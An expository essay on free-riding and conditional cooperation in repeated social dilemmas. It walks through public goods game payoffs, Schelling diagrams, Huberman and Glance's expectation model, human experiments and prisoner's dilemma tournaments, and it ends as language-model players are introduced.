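# Free-riding and conditional cooperation among different AI agents in repeated social dilemmas

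## The dilemma, the free-rider and the conditional cooperator

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. Overfishing is the usual example. Each boat does better with a bigger catch, whatever the other boats do, but the stock collapses if they all take more. The agents can be people, firms or computer programs, and the problem gets harder for programs when they meet partners they have never trained with. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), an agent in that position has to reciprocate with partners that cooperate and withstand partners that try to exploit it.

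Two strategies come up constantly in this research. Free-riding means taking the benefit of others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. Conditional cooperation means contributing more when others contribute more, and less when they contribute less. How the two fare against each other depends a good deal on the game's payoffs.

### The public goods game

Most experiments use some form of the public goods game. Each of *N* agents starts a round with the same endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor *r* and pays it out in equal shares, whoever contributed. An agent's payoff is therefore

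(endowment − own contribution) + *r* × (total contributions) / *N*

Whether there is a dilemma depends on the marginal return, *r*/*N*, which is what a contributor gets back from each unit it puts into the pool. If the marginal return is 1 or more, a contributor gets back at least what it put in, so even a selfish agent has no reason to hold back. If it is 1/*N* or less, the group as a whole gets back no more than it put in, so it gains nothing from cooperation. The dilemma exists between those two values, where a contributor loses part of each unit it puts in but the group as a whole gains. The multiplier *r* must therefore be larger than 1 and smaller than the number of agents, *N*.

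People seem to respond to where a game lies in that range. *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* links the first-round contributions of 5,220 subjects, in groups of up to 100, to the distance between the marginal return and the 1/*N* minimum.

In a game where five agents start with 20 tokens each and the pool is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, the marginal return on a contributed token is 0.32. If all five contribute everything, the pool grows from 100 tokens to 160 and each agent receives 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool grows from 80 to 128 and each agent receives 25.6. The free-rider also keeps its original 20 tokens, so it ends with 45.6, which is 13.6 more than it would have earned under full contribution. The other four lose 6.4 each, or 25.6 together, so the group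 as a whole is 12 tokens poorer.

The four contributors are exploited, meaning that they give something up to cooperate and their less cooperative partners gain more from it than they do. They are still better off than if nobody had contributed (25.6 against 20), and it is not obvious that they should stop contributing.

Within a group, whoever contributes less always earns more. All members receive the same amount from the pool, so their earnings differ only by what they kept. An agent that contributes 5 tokens less than its neighbour earns 5 more, whatever the multiplier or level of contribution. But a group of five contributors earns 160 in total, while a group of five free-riders earns 100.

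### The Schelling diagram

The economist Thomas Schelling found a way to put all of this into one picture. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, looked at either-or choices, such as wearing a helmet or not, where each person's payoff depends only on how many others choose the same way. The horizontal axis of his diagram counts the others who cooperate. Above it run two curves, one for the payoff of an agent that cooperates and one for the payoff of an agent that defects, meaning that it does not cooperate. For the five-agent game, with all-or-nothing contributions, the points on the curves are these:

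| Other agents contributing | Payoff if you contribute | Payoff if you free-ride |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| 3 | 25.6 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 45.6 |

Both lines rise to the right because each additional contributor adds 6.4 tokens to everyone's payoff. The free-rider's line is always 13.6 tokens above the contributor's, so an agent's best response (the play that earns it the most, given what its partners do) is to contribute nothing, however many others contribute. This creates a dilemma because each agent earns 32 tokens if everyone contributes (the right end of the lower line) but only 20 if no one does (the left end of the upper line).

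In such diagrams, Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating while everyone else free-rides. In the example *k* is four. Four contributors earn 25.6 each, more than the 20 they would have had without any cooperation, while three contributors earn only 19.2 each. So the contributors in this group still gain if one member free-rides, but lose if two do. In the linear game, contributors gain only if their number is greater than 1 divided by the marginal return.

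The gap between the curves can differ in size at the two ends. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), a paper on programs that learn from reward, distinguishes greed from fear. Greed means that defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating when partners cooperate, and fear means that it does so when partners defect. The two-player prisoner's dilemma and the five-agent game have both.

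Some games have only greed or only fear. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a test of language-model agents in simulated environments, instructed some copies of the model GPT-6-Luna to cooperate and others to defect, put five in a group, varied the number of cooperators from none to five, and drew Schelling diagrams from the results. In a game of harvesting apples, defectors earned more than cooperators however many agents cooperated. In a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans, there was greed but no fear, since a lone cleaner among four defectors earned more than a defector in a group where nobody cleaned. The curves rest on one model and three runs with different random seeds, and they depend on how that model acted out its instructions, so I would not rely on their exact shape. But the curves for cooperators and defectors cross in the cleaning game, and Schelling showed that when curves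 cross in this way, play tends to settle where they meet. Some agents cooperate and the rest free-ride on them, so the main question is which agents end up having to cooperate.

### Public goods, depletable resources and targets

In a public goods game, agents cooperate by contributing to a shared good, and one agent's use of the good does not reduce what is left for others. Contributions do not carry over from one round to the next.

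When overuse can deplete a shared resource, cooperating means holding back. In the Harvest game of *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, apples grow back more slowly when fewer apples remain nearby. Overharvesting therefore lowers later payoffs for every agent, including those that did not overharvest.

Free-riders also do a different sort of damage here, which Schelling illustrated with shipowners. If some owners want a lighthouse, they need only enough partners to share the cost, and it makes no difference to them how many others use the light for free. But if they want to save the whales, the number outside the agreement matters, because enough unrestrained whalers can make restraint pointless for a coalition of any size.

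The incentives change again when the group must reach a target. Suppose five agents lose everything they hold unless they contribute 60 tokens between them, so the fair share is 12 each. If the other four have put in 48, the fifth agent's 12 tokens decide whether it keeps its remaining 8 or loses everything, and contributing is its best response. If the others have already put in 60, its tokens add nothing. If they have put in only 10, even all 20 of its tokens cannot close the gap. Free-riding is therefore no longer always the best response. The best choice depends on what the others are about to do, and an agent that misjudges this in either direction can lose tokens it could have kept. *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) reports an experiment in which people played a softer version, where the return rises with early contributions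 and levels off once a critical mass has contributed.

### What repetition changes

In a single round of the public goods game the reasoning stops at zero contributions. Over many rounds, partners can answer what an agent did. (An agent may also contribute because it expects others to imitate it. In a model of 1994, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance used the name bandwagon expectations for the belief that this imitation gets stronger the more of the group already cooperates.)

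Game theorists usually start with the harshest possible response to defection, in which every agent contributes until someone defects, and then all stop for good. In the five-agent game, a defector gains 13.6 tokens now but loses 12 in every later round that is played, because its payoff falls from 32 to 20. If *p* is the chance, after each round, that there will be another, the expected loss is 12 × (*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …), or 12*p*/(1 − *p*). Defecting brings no net gain when this loss is at least 13.6, which requires *p* to be at least 13.6/25.6, or about 0.53.

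That condition is not demanding, since at *p* = 0.53 the game lasts a little over two rounds on average. For a linear game with marginal return *m*, the threshold is (1 − *m*) divided by *m*(*N* − 1), and the effect of group size depends on what else is held fixed. Doubling the group to ten raises the threshold to 0.58 if the multiplier stays at 1.6, but lowers it to 0.24 if the marginal return stays at 0.32. Adding players therefore changes both the group size and the threshold, which is why Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) held the threshold constant in their experiment on group size.

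Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. However likely another round is, "nobody ever contributes" remains an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone). Kawamura and Tse (2021), in *Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction*, use a stricter standard called risk dominance, which roughly asks whether the cooperative strategy is the better choice for a player who does not know which strategy the others have picked. In their game of four players with a marginal return of 0.5, the formula above gives a threshold of one third, while their threshold for risk dominance is 0.8.

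When an agent stops contributing to punish a defector, it also hurts every loyal contributor by the same amount, since all of them draw on the same pool. If one of the five agents is a program that never contributes, the "one defection and we all stop" rule would end cooperation after the first round, although the other four could still earn 25.6 tokens each by carrying on. They might use a more lenient rule that tolerates one free-rider and triggers only on a second. A second defector would still gain 13.6 tokens but lose only 5.6 in each later round, so the chance of another round would have to be at least 0.71 for cooperation to last. With two permanent free-riders no chance is high enough, because the three remaining contributors earn less than they would by keeping their tokens.

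All of this assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If everybody knows, every selfish agent keeps its tokens in the final round, because there are no later rounds to influence. Nothing agents do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they keep their tokens then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In theory, a group of selfish agents that knows it will play exactly eleven rounds never contributes.

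People contribute even when they know which round will be the last, although they contribute less as it approaches. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, put 180 students into fixed groups of four, with five tokens per round and a marginal return of 0.5. Some groups knew they would play six rounds and some knew they would play eleven. The rest rolled a die after each round, with a five-in-six chance of continuing. Contributions in all three conditions began at about half the endowment, although the theory predicts zero for the two fixed lengths. Late in the eleven-round games, contributions had dropped to around half a token, while groups in the die condition were still giving close to their opening 2.5. The late figures for the die condition are uncertain because few groups played that long (about four of fifteen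 would be expected to reach round eight). Two earlier experiments that Anderson and colleagues review also found a drop near a known end, but neither found a significant difference over the game as a whole.

### How people play

To explain why contributions decline even when the end is still some way off, we need to measure what people are willing to contribute. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game once, in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4. Each student first named a plain contribution, then filled in a 21-row table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A die picked one member of each group whose table would count, and for the other three the plain contribution counted. Every entry in the table could therefore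 cost the student money, and a purely selfish player had every reason to write 21 zeros.

Thirteen students, about 30%, wrote 21 zeros. Twenty-two, or half, were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the contributions of others. Six more had hump-shaped tables: they matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less. Three fitted no category. The detail that turned out to matter most is that only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly, while most of the rest gave somewhat less.

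Because the students played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation, so the tables reflect the students' own dispositions. Under the all-stop-for-good rule, purely selfish players also match each other. In a repeated game, selfish matching looks much the same from outside as matching by disposition, at least until the last round.

Forty-four students is a small sample, but Fischbacher and Gächter repeated the procedure with 140 students in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009; journal version 2010) and found fairly similar shares. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators and 23% as free-riders. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, and guessed before each round what the others would give. Contributions started at around 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

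Contributions can fall even without free-riders to make conditional cooperators feel cheated and cut back. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, contributions stayed at their opening level when every player gave exactly what it expected the others to give. When the players followed the tables that the students had filled in, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Contributions still fell when Fischbacher and Gächter removed the free-riders and gave every player the same average table, which amounts to contributing 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. If players expect the others to repeat their last contribution, 8 tokens become 4.4, then 2.8, and eventually level off near 1.7. The real decline was slower because people revised their expectations only partway towards what they had just seen. Free-riders speed up the decline, and in the simulations they mattered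 mainly in the last few rounds.

So cooperation can still decline in a group without free-riders if each member falls slightly short of matching what the others give. I find this the most useful human result to compare with experiments on programs, because it means we learn little from knowing that a group has conditional cooperators unless we also know how closely they match others' contributions. However, the tables only moderately predicted what the same people did over ten rounds. Early on, students gave more than their tables implied, perhaps to encourage others. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) have since extended the table method to groups of any size, again separating people's attitudes to cooperation from their beliefs about others.

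### How the members of a group can differ

Those tables measure differences in disposition, which among AI agents is not the same thing as the model an agent runs on. In *OpenSocialJax*, the cooperators and defectors all ran on GPT-6-Luna, with different instructions. A same-model group can therefore contain opposite strategies. A mixed group is one whose agents run on different models or follow different strategies, and when such a group fails, it can take some work to find out which difference was responsible.

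Agents also differ in ability, but the more able ones do not always cooperate more. Kawamura and Tse gave 172 participants a reasoning test after the repeated game. Higher scorers cooperated more than lower scorers when another round was likely enough to make cooperation the safer choice, and less when it was not.

Finally, agents can differ in whether they know which round is last, what instructions their partners have, and how much each partner gave. The students in the ten-round experiment saw only their group's total, so a conditional cooperator among them could tell that somebody had held back but not who.

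## Agents that expect to be imitated: Huberman and Glance's model of 1994

Under the all-stop-for-good rule, selfish agents keep contributing because a single defection ends cooperation at once. *Beliefs and Cooperation* (Huberman and Glance, 1994) instead models selfish agents that expect the rest of the group to gradually copy whatever they do. Whether an agent contributes depends on how strongly it believes the others will copy it.

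### The rule for contributing

The agents play a public goods game in which each of *n* agents either contributes or free-rides. Contributing costs an agent *c* and adds *b* to the shared pool. If *c* is 1, *b* is the multiplier and *b*/*n* is the marginal return. An agent sees only its own payoff, from which it can work out how many others contributed but not which ones.

Any reason to contribute has to come from later periods, and three quantities describe how an agent thinks about them:

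- The horizon *H* is how long the agent expects the interaction to last. A payoff *t* periods away counts for e^(−*t*/*H*) of its value. *H* = 50 corresponds to a 98% chance, after each period, that there will be another.
- The reevaluation rate α is how often agents reconsider their choice. At α = 1 each does so once per period on average, at random moments.
- The expectation function *E* is how strongly the agent believes others will copy it, given the fraction *f* of the group that already contributes.

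The agent compares a future in which it contributes with one in which it free-rides. At first the two differ only by its own contribution, which is 1/*n* of the group. Then others start to imitate it, and after *t* periods the agent expects the fraction contributing to differ by

1 − (1 − 1/*n*) × e^(−α*Et*/*n*)

In a group of 30 with *E* = 1, an agent expects its choice to change the behaviour of 64% of the group after 30 periods, compared with about 13% when *E* = 0.1. Because the exponent contains *E*/*n*, agents in larger groups expect imitation to spread more slowly.

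For any *E* above zero, the expected difference eventually approaches 1, so the agent believes that, given enough time, its own choice determines whether everyone contributes or no one does. Huberman and Glance defend this strong assumption partly with experiments by Quattrone and Tversky, who found that many people treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote, even though it doesn't affect how others vote.

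In each future period, contributing is worth *b* times the expected difference, minus *c*. Discounting these amounts and adding them up gives the total advantage of contributing:

*H*(*b* − *c*) − *Hb*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + *H*α*E*)

The agent contributes when this is positive, which happens when

*E* > (1/(*H*α)) × (*nc* − *b*)/(*b* − *c*)

The right-hand side is a threshold that rises with group size and falls when agents look further ahead or reconsider more often. If there is almost no future (*H* close to zero), no belief is strong enough and everybody free-rides.

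### Bandwagon and opportunistic expectations

Agents with bandwagon expectations, who expect more imitation when more of the group cooperates, have *E* = *f*. They contribute whenever the fraction contributing is above the threshold. Agents with opportunistic expectations have *E* = 4*f*(1 − *f*), which peaks when half the group contributes and falls to zero when nobody or everybody does. They believe their action matters little near either extreme. Huberman and Glance give the example of a public-radio listener who thinks the station already has enough donations and doesn't donate this year.

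An opportunistic agent therefore contributes only while the level of cooperation is in a middle range. Below that range, it sees too few contributors to be worth encouraging, and above that range, it expects nobody to react if it stops contributing.

For *H* = 50, *b* = 2.5, *c* = 1 and α = 1, the threshold is (*n* − 2.5)/75. Neither kind of expectation can exceed 1, so cooperation is impossible for both kinds of agent in groups of more than 77. Cooperation is the only lasting outcome in groups of up to about 10 for bandwagon agents and 18 for opportunistic ones, because in groups this small a single stray contribution is enough to make everyone else want to contribute.

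Opportunists are easier to get started than bandwagon agents because their formula includes a factor of 4. This factor makes the curve peak at 1, but it also means that when hardly anyone contributes, an opportunist's estimate of its own influence is about four times a bandwagon agent's. Huberman and Glance present the curves as representative shapes, not exact ones, so I would put little weight on the gap between 10 and 18.

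The upper limit of 77 agents also depends on their beliefs. With a multiplier of 2.5, the all-stop-for-good rule can support cooperation in a group of any size if the chance of another round is at least 40%. In Huberman and Glance's model, even a 98% chance is not enough for 78 agents, because each expects imitation to spread too slowly in a group that large.

### Two stable states and sudden switches

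Between the two critical sizes, a group can settle into either cooperation or defection. In a group of 30 bandwagon agents, the threshold is 37% contributing, or 11 agents. If more than 11 contribute, every agent that reconsiders decides to contribute, until all 30 do. If fewer than 11 contribute, every agent that reconsiders decides not to, until none do.

With perfect information, the group would stay at whatever level of cooperation it settled into. But in Huberman and Glance's model, agents don't always do what they intend. An agent that means to contribute succeeds only with probability *p*, and one that means to free-ride contributes by accident with probability 1 − *p*. The others therefore misjudge how many agents are trying to cooperate. Usually this makes a few agents switch by mistake, and they soon switch back. Very rarely, enough of them switch at once to carry the group across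 the threshold, and the rest quickly follow.

Huberman and Glance borrowed the mathematics for this from statistical physics, where shaking eventually moves a particle from a shallow valley over a ridge into a deeper one. The average time before a group switches states grows exponentially with its size, while the duration of the switch grows only logarithmically. A large group can therefore cooperate for a very long time before switching to defection, with little warning in its earlier behaviour. In *Diversity and Collective Action*, Huberman and Glance (1993) calculated that for bandwagon agents with *H* = 50, the deeper valley, and so the long-run state, is cooperation in groups of up to 40 and defection in larger ones.

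Huberman and Glance's simulation of a merger shows this switch. Two groups of six bandwagon agents, all contributing, merge into a group of 12, with *H* = 9.5 and *p* = 0.93. The merger raises the threshold from about 25% to 67%. At first nothing changes, because all 12 contribute. An agent has a reason to stop only if it sees at least four of the 12 contributions fail together, which happens less than 1% of the time with a 7% failure rate. In the run they plotted, cooperation lasted for almost 4,000 periods and then abruptly collapsed. Over many runs, it lasted about 5,000 periods on average, with a range from under 1,000 to over 10,000. When they raised the failure rate from 7% to 9%, cooperation typically lasted only hundreds of periods.

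As under the all-stop-for-good rule, the effect of group size depends on whether *b* or the marginal return stays fixed. The merger keeps *b* at 2.5, which halves the marginal return from 0.42 to 0.21. If the marginal return stayed at 0.42, *b* would rise to 5 and the threshold for 12 agents would be 18% under the same rule, lower than for six. The upper limit on group size would also disappear. Huberman and Glance acknowledge in the 1993 paper that they study goods that members divide among themselves, and that other researchers have found larger groups more likely to cooperate when one member's use takes nothing from the others.

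Glance and Huberman, in *Organizational Fluidity and Sustainable Cooperation*, looked for a way around the size limit. They split 16 agents into four clusters and had each agent give members of other clusters a quarter of the weight it gave its own, which reduced the effective group size to seven. They also ran simulations in which agents could change clusters or leave to start their own. In one simulation, all 16 began as free-riders. Most broke away, started to contribute, and then moved back together until a cluster grew too large and defection broke out again. Agents escaped each outbreak by leaving. To choose where to go, though, they had to know how much cooperation an agent in another cluster could see, and the basic model doesn't give them that information.

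### Why old information makes opportunists oscillate

The more others cooperate, the more reason a bandwagon agent has to contribute. An opportunist stops contributing when cooperation gets high, which makes it sensitive to how old its information is.

Under the rule, opportunists with *H* = 10 in a group of ten contribute when between about 15% and 85% of the group does. Huberman and Glance found that with no delay and *p* = 0.95, the number of contributors usually stayed between seven and nine. Because the agents were identical, they took turns free-riding.

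Now suppose that agents see the level of cooperation as it was a full period ago. When contributions climb past 85%, agents still see the older, lower figure and keep joining. Once they see the high figure, many stop contributing at around the same time, and agents keep stopping even after the true level has dropped back into the range where they would want to contribute. With a one-period delay and *p* = 0.99, cooperation in the simulated group oscillated widely.

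More errors steady such a group, because agents that misread the level of cooperation in different ways are less likely to switch together. Differences in belief have the same effect. With a shorter horizon and a longer delay (*H* = 5.5 and four periods), the middle range shrank to about 35–65%. The group then alternated between long spells with almost no cooperation and spells of chaotic movement, so an average over time would describe neither.

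### Who pays in a mixed group

Huberman and Glance did not mix bandwagon and opportunistic agents in one group in either *Beliefs and Cooperation* or the 1993 paper. Their rule is simple enough to apply to a mixed group by hand. They did not report the numbers below for the 30-agent group, which are calculated from that rule.

In a group of 20 bandwagon agents and 10 opportunists, with *H* = 50, *b* = 2.5, *c* = 1, α = 1, no errors and no delay, the threshold for *E* is 0.37. Bandwagon agents therefore contribute when more than about 37% of the group contributes, and opportunists contribute when between about 10% and 90% does.

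If all 30 agents start out contributing, the bandwagon agents continue, but the opportunists stop one at a time until 26 contributors are left. An opportunist that reconsiders chooses to contribute when there are 26 contributors (87%) and to free-ride when there are 27 (90%). The number of contributors therefore moves back and forth between 26 and 27, with three or four opportunists free-riding at any moment.

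Each agent would earn 1.5 per period if all 30 contributed. In the mixed group, a bandwagon agent earns about 1.20 on average and an opportunist about 1.56, because each opportunist fails to contribute a little over a third of the time. The opportunists exploit the bandwagon agents, but the bandwagon agents still earn far more than the zero they would get if cooperation collapsed.

The number of opportunists hardly affects how much the group contributes. With 10 bandwagon agents and 20 opportunists, or with 30 opportunists, total contributions would still hover at 26 or 27. The number does affect how the opportunists share the free-riding, and each does best when opportunists are rare. If there are only three among 27 bandwagon agents, contributions never fall below 90% and all three free-ride permanently.

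Bandwagon agents also protect the group against delays in information. The 10 opportunists may all stop contributing at once because their information is old, but 20 contributors remain, and a bandwagon agent still wants to contribute when 67% of the group does.

The roles can reverse when cooperation starts low. Suppose only the 10 opportunists contribute. They make up one third of the group, which is enough for them to keep contributing but just short of what the bandwagon agents need, so the bandwagon agents free-ride. Each opportunist then loses 0.17 per period, while each bandwagon agent gains 0.83. The bandwagon agents start contributing only after two accidental contributions, and some of the opportunists then go back to free-riding.

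This depends heavily on the factor of 4. Without it, an opportunist's *E* could never exceed 0.25, and no opportunist in this group would contribute. The 20 bandwagon agents would keep contributing alone if cooperation started high, earning 0.67 each. So who contributes depends on how much influence opportunists believe they have.

The members of the mixed groups in the 1993 paper have the same type of expectation but differ in the threshold at which they start to contribute. Where thresholds vary around a common average, Huberman and Glance treat the variation as extra noise. In the group of 12 from the merger, moderate variation shortened cooperation from an average of about 5,000 periods to about 1,300.

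Adding noise to a shared threshold could not reproduce the behavior of the 30-agent group, because when cooperation rises from 80% to 95%, bandwagon agents become more willing to contribute and opportunists become less willing. Huberman and Glance also drop this approach when a group consists of distinct subgroups. In one simulation, three subgroups with thresholds of 13%, 47% and 80% started out defecting and began to cooperate one after another, the most willing first.

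In another, they combined six contributors, whose threshold was 37%, with six free-riders, whose threshold was higher (the paper gives it as both 63% and 67%). Half the group contributing was enough to keep the contributors going but not to win over the free-riders, so the split lasted a long time. With these payoffs, a contributor gets 0.25 per period and a free-rider 1.25. Errors eventually tipped the group into full cooperation or full defection, with equal chances. Huberman and Glance report that a uniform group with the average threshold would usually have fallen quickly into defection, so diversity helped cooperation here, but they add that other mixtures would hurt it. Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, similarly find that diverse beliefs reduce cooperation where trust is low and increase it where trust is high.

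A more recent model suggests that partial free-riders can even keep out full ones. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) studied the hump-shaped strategy of a few of the Zurich students, who matched the others' contributions up to about half the endowment and gave less when the others gave more than that. Hump players resemble opportunists, but they react to how much others give and hold no belief about their own influence.

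Otsubo and colleagues let the hump strategy compete with perfect matching, always contributing and always free-riding, in a simulation where higher-earning strategies left more offspring. In groups of 12, with a return that rose steeply once average contributions passed one half, hump players made up about 56% of the population and unconditional contributors about 23%. Without the hump strategy, free-riders took over in groups of nine or more.

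The reason is easiest to see if the group gets the good only when average contributions exceed a threshold of half the endowment. Twelve hump players on their own never reach that threshold. If one of them always contributes everything, the other 11 settle at about 48% of their endowment, the average reaches 52%, and the group gets the good. The full contributor contributes about twice as much as anyone else, but it can still end up better off because the group would otherwise get nothing to share. This works only if hump players do not start cutting back before the group reaches the threshold. It failed in groups of 16 at the same steepness, where free-riders were the largest type and cooperation fell to about 5%.

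### Self-interest and beliefs that never change

Huberman and Glance call their agents' rule conditional cooperation, and a bandwagon agent looks like a conditional cooperator from the outside. But it contributes because it expects to gain from being imitated, and it would stop if it learned that nobody would copy it. By contrast, half the students in Zurich gave more when others did, even though they had no later rounds to influence.

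The rule also predicts more extreme behaviour than people show. In the die-rolling game of Anderson and colleagues, it puts the bandwagon threshold at 33%, so if half of the bandwagon agents contributed at first, all of them should soon contribute. The students' contributions instead stayed near half their endowment. The comparison is rough because the students could contribute any amount, while the model's agents can only contribute or not.

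The theory is also an approximation for large groups, in which only the average level of cooperation matters. Huberman and Glance acknowledge this and ran simulations partly to check the approximation. The simulations support the prediction of sudden switches even in groups of 10 or 12, but they use the same decision rule as the theory, so they don't test whether real agents decide this way.

I think the model's most serious limitation is that the agents never check their beliefs. A bandwagon agent can watch its group for thousands of periods without revising its belief about how much others copy it. In the 30-agent group that started with low cooperation, the opportunists keep losing money because they believe the others are about to follow.

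Expectations do change in Janssen, Manning and Udiani's *The effect of social preferences on the evolution of cooperation* (2014). Each agent has a level of trust, the share of its group that it expects to contribute, and updates it after seeing what the others do. Agents also care to varying degrees about the others' earnings, and can copy these attitudes from agents that earn more. More cooperative groups sometimes replace less cooperative ones. The multiplier is 2.5, as in Huberman and Glance's examples.

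Cooperation dropped sharply when groups reached 16 members, or 32 if contributors could pay to punish free-riders. Janssen and colleagues compared this result with an earlier model by Boyd and others in which agents followed fixed strategies. Agents with trust cooperated more in small groups, but their cooperation fell more steeply as groups grew. A defector in their model adds nothing to the pool and also lowers the trust of the others, some of whom then stop contributing although they care about each other's earnings as much as before. The comparison does not show how much of the steeper fall comes from trust alone, because Janssen and colleagues added trust and concern for others' earnings at the same time.

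## Tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, from simple programs to language models

With only two players, an agent can retaliate against a defector without hurting anyone else. The standard two-player game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs per round are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
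|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two defectors get 1 point each and two cooperators get 3 each. If any defection ends cooperation for good, a player who defects gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one half.

### Axelrod's tournaments and tit-for-tat

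The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for this game and described the first results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received fourteen programs and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the program with the highest total score won. Tit-for-tat, a very short program submitted by Anatol Rapoport, came first. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and called for new entries. He received 62, and tit-for-tat won again. In this second tournament, matches ended at random so that nobody could plan a defection for a known last round.

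Tit-for-tat won without ever outscoring a partner. It defects only in the round after its partner defects, so by the end of a match it has defected either as often as its partner or one time fewer. The two players' scores differ only in rounds where one defects alone and gets 5 points while the other gets 0. Tit-for-tat therefore finishes either level with its partner or exactly five points behind.

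Tit-for-tat loses a 200-round match against a program that always defects, 199 to 204. But two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each when they play each other, while two constant defectors earn only 200 each. In a round-robin tournament with two of each, each tit-for-tat player totals 998 points and each constant defector totals 608, even though the defectors never lose a match.

How well a program does depends on the other entrants. The top eight programs in the first tournament never defected first, and they scored well largely because they played each other. Axelrod worked out that tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won that tournament if anyone had submitted it. Someone submitted it to the second tournament, where it came 24th. One of its opponents there, Tester, opens with a defection to check whether its partner retaliates. If the partner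 doesn't, Tester soon settles into defecting every other round. Tit-for-two-tats never faces two defections in a row, so it keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points per round to Tester's 4.

### Extortion of a partner that adapts

Tester profits from a partner that is slow to react. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can also be exploitable because it adapts well. Their extortion strategy forces a fixed relation between the two players' average scores over a long match:

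own score − 1 = χ × (partner's score − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point. With χ = 3, the extortioner earns three points above that level for every point its partner earns above it.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a test of social behaviour in language models, used a version with χ = 3. It defects in the first round, and after that its chance of cooperating depends only on what happened in the previous round:

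| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation | (Own score − 1) − 3 × (partner's score − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | −13/13 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the average change in the extortioner's move from one round to the next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the move is always between 0 and 1. In every row the change is one thirteenth of the number in the last column, so the last column must average zero too. This gives the equation above with χ = 3, whatever the partner does.

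If the partner always defects, both players score 1 point per round. If it learns to cooperate fully, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the partner averages about 1.91 points per round while the extortioner averages 3.73. A partner that moves towards whatever raises its own score therefore ends up always cooperating, for much less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. Refusing to cooperate lowers the partner's own score, and it helps only if the extortioner can change its behaviour. Tit-for-tat satisfies the same equation with χ = 1, which forces equal scores in the long run.

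Two extortioners, though, earn only 1 each, because both defect in the first round and never stop. An extortioner also earns 1 in the long run against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat forces equal scores, the extortioner forces its own gain above 1 to be three times its opponent's, and both conditions hold only if each player scores 1. A few extortioners therefore cannot spread in a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 from one another. They can spread among unconditional cooperators, but their advantage shrinks as they multiply and meet each other more often. With the payoffs above, the two types earn the same (about 2.5) once extortioners make up four ninths of the population.

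Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, found that extortioners persist only in very small populations, where outscoring a partner matters more because that partner is a large part of the competition. In larger populations, extortion helped cooperation evolve but was not the stable outcome.

### Working out what kind of partner it is

An extortioner is most successful against partners that look only at their own scores. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that also infers its partner's motives. It assigns probabilities to what its partner may want and believe, and updates them after every action. It gives weight to the partner's payoff only to the extent that it believes the partner is cooperating on the same terms.

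A made-up example shows why this helps when players make mistakes. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator that cooperates 90% of the time or a free-rider that cooperates 10% of the time. Each act of cooperation multiplies the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by nine, and each defection divides them by nine. If the partner's first move is a defection, the chance that it is a reciprocator drops to 10%. If the same defection comes after five rounds of cooperation, the odds that it is a reciprocator are still more than 6,000 to one. There is then little reason to retaliate, but tit-for-tat would do so in both cases.

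In evolutionary competitions, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat existing fixed strategies and sustained cooperation over a wider range of error rates. Because it reasons about payoffs and motives, it can also cooperate in new games. Its judgement still depends on which kinds of partner it considers possible. If none of its hypotheses resembled an extortioner, it would mistake an extortioner for another kind of partner.

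### Language models choosing one move at a time

Language models can also form hypotheses about a partner. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) asked models to explain each move before making it. Before each move, they gave the model the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round and its history with that partner, and told it to maximise its total score. The models competed against ten programs, including tit-for-tat and a Bayesian player that considers only four types of partner and plays the best response to the most likely one.

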